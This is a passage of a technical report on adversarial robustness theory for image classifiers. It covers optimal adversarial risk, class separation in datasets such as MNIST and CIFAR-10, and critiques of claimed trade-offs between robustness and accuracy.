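The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, because variation perpendicular to μ helps neither the classifier nor the adversary. But it greatly affects whether a sample contains conflicts. In 784 dimensions, with the same μ and σ, an A input and a B input are typically √(4 × 2² + 2 × 784) ≈ 40 apart. At ε = 1 they conflict only if they are at most 2 apart, so a sample of a few thousand examples will almost certainly contain no conflict. The matching method would then give a lower bound of 0, although every classifier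 has an adversarial risk of at least 15.9% on this distribution.

### How the best boundary depends on the norm

The plane perpendicular to μ is optimal at every l2 budget in this example, so protecting against attack costs no ordinary accuracy. To see why, consider a linear classifier that outputs A when w·x > 0. With θ for the angle between w and μ, its adversarial risk is

Q((‖μ‖ cos θ − ε)/σ)

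Tilting the plane away from θ = 0 reduces ‖μ‖ cos θ by the same amount whatever the budget, so θ = 0 is always best. This works because the radius of an l2 ball and the variance of the data are both the same in every direction.

Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some linear classifier stays optimal for any covariance Σ that the two classes share and for any attacker whose allowed changes form a closed, convex, symmetric set, such as a ball in the l2 or max norm. The direction of the best plane, however, may now depend on ε. For a weight vector w, the adversarial risk is

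Q((w·μ − ε‖w‖\*) / √(wᵀΣw))

where ‖w‖\* is the most that a change of size 1 can alter w·x. For an l2 attacker this is the l2 norm of w, and for a max-norm attacker it is the sum of the absolute weights. The best attack again shifts each class by a fixed vector. It cancels as much of μ as the budget allows, measured in standard deviations rather than in raw distance.

Suppose two classes differ in two independent coordinates. The first has class means of ±1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has class means of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The second separates the classes better, since its means lie 2 standard deviations from zero, compared with 1.5 for the first. But an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 could shift both of the second coordinate's means to zero.

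| Weights | Error without an attack | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 16), best without an attack | 0.6% | 19.2% |
| (3, 4), best at ε = 0.5 | 2.0% | 10.3% |

The robust classifier relies less on the second coordinate, which is precise but fragile. This almost halves the adversarial risk but more than triples the ordinary error. No classifier has the lowest value in both columns, so the designer has to choose which to minimize. The best attack on the robust classifier moves each input by 0.3 in the first coordinate and 0.4 in the second.

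A max-norm attacker creates the same kind of trade-off even when all coordinates have equal variance. Suppose one coordinate has means ±2, another 400 have means ±0.1, and every standard deviation is 1. The weak coordinates together carry as much information as the strong one, so the best classifier without an attack uses them all and has an error of 0.23%. A max-norm budget of 0.1 lets the attacker cancel all 400 weak means, which raises this classifier's error to 9.0%. The best classifier under that attack ignores the weak coordinates and has an adversarial risk of 2.9% and an ordinary error of 2.3%. An l2 attacker with a budget of 0.1 could raise the original classifier's error only to 0.32%, and no other classifier would do better under that attack.

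Bhagoji and colleagues think this explains "non-robust features", which help classify clean data but can be erased by an attacker. They attribute these features to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the geometry of the data. Whether a feature is non-robust therefore depends on the threat model as well as on the feature itself.

### Estimating the boundary from examples

These calculations assume that the designer knows μ. Bhagoji and colleagues also derive the lowest expected adversarial risk that any learning rule can reach from n examples, when the coordinates of μ are themselves random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. For σ = 1, an l2 attacker and many dimensions d, their result is approximately

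Q(‖μ‖ / √(1 + d/(n‖μ‖²)) − ε)

The tilted-plane formula applies again, with cos θ = 1/√(1 + d/(n‖μ‖²)). The learner has to estimate the direction of μ, and errors in hundreds of coordinates together tilt the plane noticeably. With d = 784 and ‖μ‖ = 2, a learner with 196 examples has an ordinary error of about 7.9% instead of 2.3%, and an adversarial risk at ε = 1 of about 34% instead of 15.9%. With 1,960 examples, the figures fall to 2.8% and 18%. The tilt adds far more percentage points to the adversarial risk than to the ordinary error because the attacked inputs lie where the classes are denser.

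### Signal and noise in a trained transformer

Benign overfitting means that a model fits its training data perfectly, including noise or wrong labels, and still predicts new data well. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, show that it can also occur under adversarial training. Their classes have opposite means ±μ plus random noise, and a small share of the labels may be wrong. The data have so many more dimensions than examples that a plane very probably separates the training data, wrong labels included, even when the class distributions overlap. Chen and colleagues assume that ε is smaller than the margin, the distance from the best separating plane to the nearest training example. The ε-balls around training examples with different labels therefore never meet, and the theorem does not cover larger ε.

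Zhang and colleagues study when adversarial training of a simplified vision transformer succeeds. Their attacker has a separate budget for each image patch. The patch that carries the class signal equals μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. The two signals are perpendicular and have the same length, ‖μ‖. The noise in the remaining patches is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and is perpendicular to both signals. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where d is the number of values per patch.

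The main theorem covers two ranges of ε, given a sufficiently wide network, small learning rates and suitable starting weights:

- If ε is at most of the order of ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the hidden dimension of the attention mechanism, the model learns to attend to the signal patch. The number of training examples times SNR² must be at least of constant order.
- If ε is larger than that but at most of the order of ‖μ‖, the attention weights stay almost uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It needs a higher SNR or more examples, and training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches.

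In both ranges, the theorem states that the model fits the attacked training data and that, with high probability, its adversarial risk on new data is at most

exp(−C × d × SNR² × (1 − ε/‖μ‖)²)

for some unspecified constant C. Since d × SNR² equals ‖μ‖²/σ², the exponent is −C(‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ². The tail Q((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ) for two normal distributions with opposite means shrinks in the same way. A second theorem states that every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4 once ε reaches ‖μ‖, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that their range of budgets is almost tight.

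The exact optimum follows from a direct calculation that is not in the paper. The two signals are perpendicular vectors of length ‖μ‖, so they are √2 × ‖μ‖ apart and their midpoint is ‖μ‖/√2 ≈ 0.71‖μ‖ from each. An attacker with at least this budget can replace the signal patch with the midpoint in both classes and leave the noise unchanged. The noise has the same distribution in both classes, so the altered inputs contain no information about the label. Every classifier is wrong half the time, and R* = 1/2. For any smaller budget, the balls around the two signals do not meet, so a classifier that uses only the signal patch and picks the nearer signal makes no errors, and R* = 0.

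The minimum error therefore jumps from 0 to 1/2 at ε = 0.71‖μ‖, whatever the noise level. The second theorem is correct, but its bound on the error is too low and starts at too large an ε. The calculation also limits the constant hidden in "of the order of ‖μ‖" in the main theorem. At ε = 0.8‖μ‖, for example, the upper bound would be exp(−0.04 × C × ‖μ‖²/σ²), which approaches zero as the noise shrinks, although the true minimum is 1/2. The theorem can hold only if the hidden constant is below 1/√2. The factor (1 − ε/‖μ‖)² is also misleading about where robustness ends, since it reaches zero only at ε = ‖μ‖.

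Training can fail at perturbation budgets well below the one at which the signals meet. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on inputs with two patches, using budgets ε of 0.02‖μ‖, 0.1‖μ‖ and 0.5‖μ‖. The training loss converged to zero at the two smaller budgets but did not fall at the largest. They link this failure to the theorem about budgets of at least ‖μ‖, but at 0.5‖μ‖ the signals do not meet and a perfect classifier exists.

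Uniform attention is a more likely explanation. When a model averages M patches with equal weights, the attacker can use the budget in all M patches against the same linear score. Even with the best weight vector, which points along μ₊ − μ₋, such a model withstands only budgets below ‖μ‖/(M√2). For two patches, the limit is about 0.35‖μ‖. If attention stays uniform at moderate budgets, as the theorem states, the theorem's hidden constant must be even smaller.

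### Existence of a best classifier

Without an attack, a designer can choose the likelier label at each input separately. This no longer works under attack, because the label at one point affects every example within ε of it. There might then be no classifier that attains the lowest possible risk, only an endless series of slightly better ones.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, cite several proofs that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists for two classes. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, by Natalie Frank, states the result for closed balls in any norm and adds that a best attack exists. This attack, like the midpoint strategy for finite datasets, does not depend on the classifier. The shift by ε between the two normal distributions is one such attack. Frank and Niles-Weed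 prove a similar result for the losses used in training, and suggest that it may explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool another.

Pydi and Jog found a technical problem in defining the adversarial risk. Even when a classifier's regions are Borel sets (the standard sets to which probability theory assigns probabilities), the set of inputs from which an attacker can reach a region is not always one. Frank and Niles-Weed solve this by proving that the set is always universally measurable. The universally measurable sets are a slightly larger family than the Borel sets, and their probabilities are also well defined.

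### Uniqueness and the training loss

Several classifiers can minimize the adversarial risk, but many differences between them are irrelevant. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if any relabeling of the points where they differ leaves the risk at its minimum. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

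Suppose both classes are uniformly distributed on the same ball of radius ε around the origin. The attacker can move every input to the origin, so R* = 1/2, and a classifier that always outputs A is optimal. A classifier that outputs A up to a distance of 2ε from the origin and B beyond it is equivalent, and therefore also optimal, because no attacked input gets further than 2ε from the origin. Always outputting B is optimal too, but it is not equivalent to always outputting A. A classifier that outputs B at the origin and A everywhere else is a mixture of these two, but its adversarial risk is 1, because the attacker can move every A input to the origin and every B input to some other point.

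For classes with densities on the number line, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose A regions are intervals longer than 2ε, with gaps longer than 2ε between them. A shorter interval cannot contain a whole perturbation set, so it makes no example of its own class robust and may make examples of the other class vulnerable.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, when the classes have densities, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when all optimal classifiers have the same error on class A or all have the same error on class B. For the two normal distributions with means μ and −μ and equal variances, uniqueness holds for every ε below ‖μ‖. When ε ≥ ‖μ‖, always outputting A and always outputting B are both optimal, but the first errs only on class B and the second only on class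 A, so uniqueness fails.

Uniqueness matters because training minimises a smoother loss instead of the 0-1 loss. In the two-class case, a network computes a score f(x) and outputs A if the score is positive. The training loss is φ(f(x)) for class A and φ(−f(x)) for class B, which is the cross-entropy when φ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)). Such a loss is adversarially consistent if driving the worst-case training loss to its minimum always drives the adversarial risk to R*.

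No convex loss, including the cross-entropy, is adversarially consistent for every distribution. Convexity means that the average of φ(t) and φ(−t) is never below φ(0), so where the attacker can make the classes equally likely, no score does better than zero, and scores close to zero do almost as well. But the sign of such a score still determines the predicted class. In the shared-ball example, let the score be −1/n at the origin and 1/n everywhere else. As n grows, the worst-case cross-entropy approaches its minimum, ln 2, but the adversarial risk stays at 1, twice the optimum. The problem can also affect only a small part of a distribution. If 90% of the data are well separated and 10% lie in such a ball, the optimal adversarial risk is 5%, but scores that approach the minimum cross-entropy can still have a risk of 10%.

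Frank's 2025 paper brings together the conditions under which minimising a convex loss under attack leads to the optimal adversarial risk. If the classes have densities, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack is also adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. An equivalent condition is that, under some optimal attack, inputs at which both classes are equally likely have zero probability. For the two normal distributions with ε < ‖μ‖, these inputs form only the middle plane, which has zero probability, so minimising the cross-entropy leads to the optimal adversarial risk.

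Some non-convex losses avoid the problem for every distribution. The ramp loss is 1 for scores below zero, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores. Its average over the scores ρ and −ρ is 1/2, below its value of 1 at zero, so keeping scores near zero never minimizes the expected loss. However, the loss is flat for every misclassified input, so those inputs give gradient descent no direction to follow.

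The paper's new results concern the speed of convergence. For losses that are consistent for every distribution, the gap between a model's adversarial risk and R* is at most a constant times the corresponding gap in its worst-case training loss. Convex losses have a similar guarantee if, under an optimal attack, the probability of class A at each altered input stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2. The shifted normal distributions do not meet this condition, because the probability passes continuously through 1/2 at the middle plane. For such cases, the paper proves a bound that depends on the distribution, but whether that bound is the best possible is an open problem.

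## Class separation in image datasets and the errors of trained models

Nobody knows the class densities of photographs, so researchers measure the distances between images in a dataset and compare them with 2ε. At the values of ε most papers use, balls of radius ε around images of different classes almost never intersect, yet trained networks still make many errors on adversarially perturbed images.

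### Distances in the max norm

Yang and colleagues searched four datasets for the closest images with different labels, measuring distance in the max norm. Two of the datasets are new to this report: SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which has images from some of the ImageNet classes, sorted into nine groups. The last column of the table gives half the training distance, which is the radius at which conflicts begin.

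| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images | First conflict in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

All of these distances exceed 2ε. The margin is thinnest on SVHN, where conflicts begin at one and a half times the usual budget.

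Yang and colleagues got the last two rows only after removing a few images. In SVHN, they removed three of the 73,257 training examples, because one picture occurs twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another is so noisy that its label is doubtful. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures occur twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more are very noisy. With the duplicates left in, the smallest distance between classes is zero in both datasets.

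The removal changes the optimal adversarial risk far less than it changes the smallest distance. The SVHN duplicate forces only one error, which adds about 0.0014% to the optimal risk. The smallest distance depends on a single pair of images, so one labelling mistake can change it greatly.

### Distances in the l2 norm

The l2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images is at least their max-norm distance and at most 55.4 times as large. Since the smallest max-norm distance between images of different classes is 0.212, the smallest l2 distance is between 0.212 and 11.7, and the perturbation sets of different classes first meet at an l2 budget between 0.106 and 5.9. The usual l2 budget of 0.5 falls inside that range, so these figures don't settle whether the sets overlap at that budget.

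Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured the l2 distances directly in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*. Their datasets include STL-10, which contains 96-by-96-pixel colour photographs.

| Dataset | Smallest l2 distance within the training set | Smallest l2 distance from test to training images | First conflict in the training set | Same budget as a root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.398 | 2.775 | 1.20 | 10.9/255 |
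| CIFAR-10 | 2.830 | 2.836 | 1.42 | 6.5/255 |
| STL-10 | 15.25 | 12.93 | 7.63 | 11.7/255 |

On CIFAR-10, the first conflict appears at almost three times the usual budget of 0.5. On MNIST, the budget of 1.58 from the comparison of certified classifiers is already larger than the budget at which the first conflict appears. For CIFAR-100, Park and colleagues report a smallest l2 distance of 0, which would mean identical images with different labels, but also a smallest max-norm distance of 0.067. Identical images are at distance 0 in every norm, so the two figures can't come from the same set of images.

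The closest pair of images from different classes is unusually close. Dai and colleagues computed, for each class, the average l2 distance from an image to the nearest image of any other class. This average ranges from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for the digit 0 on MNIST, and from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks on CIFAR-10. The perturbation set of a typical CIFAR-10 image therefore doesn't overlap with that of an image from another class until the budget reaches 4 or 5, around ten times the usual one.

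CIFAR-10 looks better separated than MNIST on this measure, but it also has four times as many values per image. Dividing the average distances by √d reverses the order, giving about 0.17 per value for CIFAR-10 and 0.21 for MNIST. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, notes that separation has no standard measure for concrete datasets and that properties of the data are hard to change one at a time. For instance, reducing the number of dimensions should make robust learning easier, but it also leaves fewer features for telling the classes apart.

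### Two classes: optimum and trained network

Bhagoji and colleagues compared the optimal adversarial risk with that of a trained network on classes 3 and 7 of three datasets: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They computed the optimum from 2,000 training images per class. Under the max norm the classes were so far apart that the bounds were of little interest, so the main experiment used l2 balls.

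On the first two datasets, a three-layer convolutional network reached 99.9% ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a larger network, a ResNet-18, reached 97%. Both were trained adversarially with projected gradient descent and tested with the same kind of attack on the images used for the bound. A stronger attack might have found more errors, so the measured gap between network and optimum is, if anything, too small.

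The networks did worse than the optimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, training no longer converged:

| Dataset | Largest l2 budget at which training converged | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8 | 35/255 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8 | 44/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 6.9/255 |

Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that at these budgets a large fraction of the attacked images lies close to the boundary. At ε = 1.5, two images conflict only if they are at most 3.0 apart. In CIFAR-10, training images of different classes are at least 2.83 apart, and a cat image is on average 9.93 from the nearest image of any other class. Overlap therefore forces almost no errors at this budget, so the failure on CIFAR-10 must come from the network or its training.

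### Three and ten classes

Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with more classes. Their three-class problems used 1,000 training images per class, either of the digits 1, 4 and 7 or of planes, birds and ships. They trained the networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its output within the ball, because it did better than standard adversarial training.

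On the CIFAR-10 training images, TRADES could not get the adversarial risk much below 0.6 at a budget where the optimum is close to 0. Random guessing among three classes gives 0.67, so the network failed to fit data it had already seen. Larger networks reduced the risk at ε = 1 but hardly at all at larger budgets. The gap between the achieved and optimal risk was also much wider than in earlier two-class experiments, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that robust training works less well as classes are added.

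The exact optimum took too long to compute for all ten classes and the full training sets, so Dai and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the lower bound from pairs took about three minutes, the bound that adds triples took almost three hours, and the one that adds groups of four did not finish within a day. Adding these larger groups made little difference. At ε = 3 they found 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four with a common point, and none of these changed the bound. In the three-class problems, triples mattered only once the optimal risk was above 0.4. The upper and lower bounds began to diverge at about ε = 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

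A few pairs of classes account for most of the unavoidable errors. On MNIST at ε = 3, the pairs 4 and 9 and 7 and 9 have a far higher optimal risk than any other pair. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, birds and deer have the highest optimal risk, and the risk is also high for frogs paired with either.

Dai and colleagues then compared their lower bounds with the scores of the best certified models on a public leaderboard as of 2023.

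| Dataset | l2 budget | Certified error of the best model | Lower bound for any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0 |

Only the zero for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 can be exact. The other three budgets exceed the smallest ε that produces a conflict in the training set, so at least one error is unavoidable and their zeros must have been rounded. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone, Dai and colleagues report an optimal risk of 0.45% at ε = 2.

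The gap of 60 percentage points between the model and the bound at ε = 1 may arise because the model fails under attack, because the certificate is too weak, or both. It may also arise because leaderboards normally score models on test images, while the bound describes training images, which a classifier could in principle memorise.

### What a lower bound of zero proves

If no balls of different classes meet, some classifier has a robust accuracy of 1 on exactly those images. New images can add conflicts. Dai and colleagues computed the optimal risk for the digits 1, 4 and 7 on samples of different sizes:

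| l2 budget | 1,000 training images per class | All training images | 1,000 test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% | 1.49% |
| 3.0 | 8.77% | 10.98% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% | 21.81% |

At ε = 2, the bound more than doubles when the sample grows from 1,000 images per class to the full training set, which gives each image about six times as many images of other classes to conflict with. At ε = 3.5, where many images in the small sample already have conflicts, the bound rises by only an eighth. The small training sample and the test set are the same size and give similar values.

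In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues assigned random labels to the images and measured the max-norm distances again. The smallest distance within the CIFAR-10 training set fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice what separation at the usual budget requires. On MNIST it fell from 0.737 to 0.231, just above the required 0.2. The lower bound on both randomly labelled training sets is therefore 0 at the usual budgets. But on new images with random labels, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above about 10%, even without an attack. The experiment shows that the real labels give larger separations, as Yang and colleagues intended, and also that a zero bound on a sample is compatible with a very large error on the distribution.

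A sample can give a lower bound of 0 on adversarial risk even when every classifier has a high adversarial risk and the ordinary error is zero. Suppose each of two classes consists of a billion equally likely images, and the perturbation set of each image overlaps that of exactly one image in the other class. Every classifier then has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2. A sample of 5,000 images per class contains 25 million pairs from different classes, and each pair has a one in a billion chance of overlapping. The expected number of overlapping pairs is 0.025, so about 97.5% of such samples would give a lower bound of 0.

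Disjoint balls around the CIFAR-10 training images also leave most test images uncovered. Park and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest training image in l2 distance and got only 35.46% right. For the other 64.54%, the nearest training image belongs to a different class. The smallest distance they found between test and training images of different classes was 2.836, so every training image is at least that far from these test images. Almost two thirds of the test images therefore lie outside every training ball of radius 2.8, and a classifier defined only by its labels on those balls could output anything there. On MNIST the nearest-neighbour rule gets 96.92% right, so this argument applies to only about 3% of the test images.

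How many examples a learner needs depends on how far the separation exceeds the budget. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, show that the lower bound of order d/n for linear classifiers disappears if a plane separates the classes with a margin of ε + γ on each side instead of just ε. They give an algorithm whose expected adversarial risk is then at most of the order of

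Δ² / (γ² n)

where Δ is the largest distance between any two inputs. The number of dimensions no longer appears. With Δ = 50 and γ = 0.5, the expression is 10,000/n. At γ = 0.05 it is 1,000,000/n, so a tenth of the extra margin calls for a hundred times as many examples.

The CIFAR-10 distances don't provide such a margin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure the margin from a plane that separates the two classes, and there may be no such plane even when every image in one class is far from every image in the other.

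### Ceilings from Bayes error and from concentration

The Bayes error, the lowest ordinary error any classifier can reach on a distribution, also limits robust accuracy. Adversarial risk is never below ordinary risk, so robust accuracy cannot exceed one minus the Bayes error at any budget. The duplicates in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are a small example of this. If 1% of a dataset's images had ambiguous labels that were right only half the time, robust accuracy could be at most 99.5%.

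A tighter ceiling on robust accuracy takes the attack into account. An attacker may add random noise from the ball of radius ε, so the Bayes error of the noisy distribution is a lower bound on the optimal adversarial risk. Computing this bound requires the class densities. If each training image is spread over its own ball, the bound is 0 whenever the balls are disjoint, which adds nothing to the conflict test. A positive bound then requires an assumption about the density between the images, such as a normal distribution or a smoothing width. If the assumed density is too wide, the classes overlap more in the calculation than in reality, and a real classifier could exceed the calculated ceiling.

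Even with the right densities, random noise is a weak attack in high dimensions. When the two normal distributions, with means 2 and −2 along one direction and a standard deviation of 1, are in 784 dimensions, uniform noise from a ball of radius 1 hardly changes the coordinate that separates the classes. The Bayes error therefore stays at 2.3%, which gives a ceiling of 97.7% on robust accuracy, but the best classifier reaches only 84.1%.

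Concentration, another property in the survey by Xiong and colleagues, limits robustness even when the data contain no close pairs. It describes how fast a region gains probability as it expands. Suppose the inputs follow a single normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a classifier is wrong on a region with probability 1%. At least half of all inputs then lie within 2.33 of that region, whatever its shape. Two random inputs in 784 dimensions are about 40 apart, so an attacker can move half of the inputs into the region by changing them by a small fraction of that distance. The attack succeeds if the true class stays the same.

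Bhagoji and colleagues note that such results start from a classifier's ordinary error, so they don't restrict a classifier that makes no ordinary errors, and that they are informative only above some critical budget. The results also require a distribution that concentrates in this way. A normal distribution does, but nobody has shown that the distribution of photographs resembles one, and Xiong and colleagues criticise much of the theory for relying on such simple synthetic models.

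### Is a trade-off with accuracy inevitable?

Adversarially trained networks are often less accurate on unaltered images. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the data can cause this conflict between robustness and accuracy. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the 2019 construction has two classes, and the first feature of each input is the label, flipped with a small probability. Each of the many other features follows a normal distribution whose mean is r for one class and −r for the other. The attacker has a max-norm budget of at least 2r.

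Suppose the first feature is 1 or −1 and wrong 5% of the time, and there are 400 weak features with r = 0.15 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the weak features has an ordinary error of 0.13%. But an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can shift every weak mean from 0.15 to −0.15 or from −0.15 to 0.15, so that the weak features indicate the wrong class. The error of this classifier then rises to 99.87%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has an error of 5% with or without the attack, because a change of 0.3 cannot change the sign of that feature.

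No classifier can have both advantages. An attacked input of class A has the same weak features as an unaltered input of class B, so only the first feature distinguishes them. An attacked input is at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the attack on A as under the unaltered class B. If the classifier correctly outputs A for an attacked input, it misclassifies the same input when it comes from B. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times its ordinary error, so a classifier with an ordinary error of 1% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

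The proof is sound, but it depends on the norm and on the overlap between classes. An l2 attacker with the same budget of 0.3 would raise the weak-feature classifier's error only from 0.13% to 0.35%. Yang and colleagues object that normal distributions always overlap, whereas real image classes are separated, and conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". They also trained networks on both the training and test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network classified 100% of the test images correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack, so the architecture can represent a robust and accurate solution.

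Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. They concede that measurements on a sample don't imply perfect robustness on the distribution, and their random-label experiment shows how large the gap between the two can be. They also compare the requirement ε ≥ 2r with image datasets in which ε is far below r, but r is defined differently in the two cases. It is half the distance between two class averages in one feature in the construction, and half the distance between the two closest images in the datasets. Two classes can have nearly equal averages in most features even if no two images are close together.

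Yang and colleagues establish that conflicts in these datasets don't cause the observed loss of accuracy. Their results for CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 0.031 suggest what does. The training column follows from the test results and generalisation gaps they report. Dropout is a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
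|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, strongest penalty | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| The same with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

At this budget the networks fit the training images robustly, but they lose about half of that robustness on new images. Dropout narrows the gap mostly by lowering robustness on the training images, and it raises robustness on the test images by less than four percentage points. In the l2 experiments of Dai and colleagues, which used larger budgets, the networks already failed on the training images.

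The loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training also varies between datasets. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the smaller of two networks reached 99.3% ordinary accuracy with adversarial training and 99.2% with ordinary training, while adversarial training raised its robust accuracy from 60% to 97%. On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by about three percentage points. Since the trade-off nearly vanishes on some datasets, it is hardly inevitable in general, though it may still be unavoidable on harder ones.

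Park and colleagues give a different argument against Yang's group. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Real datasets are far from meeting this condition. In CIFAR-10, images of the same class can be more than 50 apart, while the closest images of different classes are 2.83 apart. Since the nearest-neighbour rule does badly on raw pixels, Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is inherent in the input space.

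The rule that classifies images by closeness in pixel space gets 35% of CIFAR-10 right, while an ordinary network gets 93%, so the rule's errors don't limit what other classifiers can do. Its low accuracy shows that closeness in pixel space is a poor guide to class, which is why separation between classes alone helps a learner so little.

The results for trained networks in the same paper suggest the opposite. Park and colleagues train the internal features so that images of the same class move closer together and images of different classes move apart, even under attack. On CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255, their network's ordinary accuracy is 91.0%, compared with 92.9% for ordinary training and 83.8% for standard adversarial training. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack is 57.8%, compared with 49.2% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the method still lowers ordinary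 accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. The attack may have missed some errors, but that would not affect the ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at least, most of the ordinary accuracy lost in standard adversarial training can be recovered with the same data and architecture.

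## Perturbations that change the true class, and the choice of budget

On MNIST, the perturbation sets of training images from different classes do not overlap until the max-norm budget reaches 0.369. But a budget of 0.3 is enough to turn some digits into others, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

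This is possible because a conflict involves two images from the dataset, while a ball also contains many images outside the dataset. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, which helps explain why images of different classes are so far apart. But people can read a light grey stroke on a dark grey background. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade part of a white stroke to 0.6 and raise black background pixels to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset collected the way MNIST was might not contain their altered digits.

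### Digits that people read as another class

Tramèr and colleagues altered digits automatically by slightly rotating and shifting images of other classes, finding the one nearest to the original, and changing the original towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

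| Permitted change | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Max norm, ε = 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| Max norm, ε = 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| Max norm, ε = 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| Max norm, ε = 0.4 | by hand | 88% |
| Any change to a few pixels (26 on average) | automatic | 55% |

One of the tested networks had a certified robust accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set at a max-norm budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that budget, it output the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human readers on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The certificate correctly proves that the output stays the same throughout the ball, but this is the wrong behaviour wherever the digit has become a different one.

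Adversarial training made this failure more common. Among the digits to which people gave a new label after perturbation at ε = 0.3, an undefended network also gave the new label for 33%, while a network trained at that budget did so for none. These percentages come from a small number of images, but across networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, those with larger budgets also agreed with people less often.

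Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how such a network can still do well on test data. The first feature of each input is 1/2 for class A and −1/2 for class B, and it alone defines the true class. A second feature is 1 for A and −1 for B in, say, 99% of the collected data, but is almost unrelated to the class outside this dataset. The attacker has a budget of 0.99. A classifier that uses the first feature is always right, but the attacker can reverse the sign of that feature on every input, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 100%. A classifier that uses the second feature has an adversarial risk of 1%, because reversing the sign of that feature takes a change of more than 1. The classifier that ignores the feature defining the true class therefore has the lower standard adversarial risk. The attacker changes only one feature, so the result is the same for the l2 norm and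 the max norm.

On photographs, l2 distance is also a poor guide to whether the class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, an l2 change of 19. Random noise with the same l2 norm was imperceptible. If the object in a picture is small, a small l2 change can cover it entirely.

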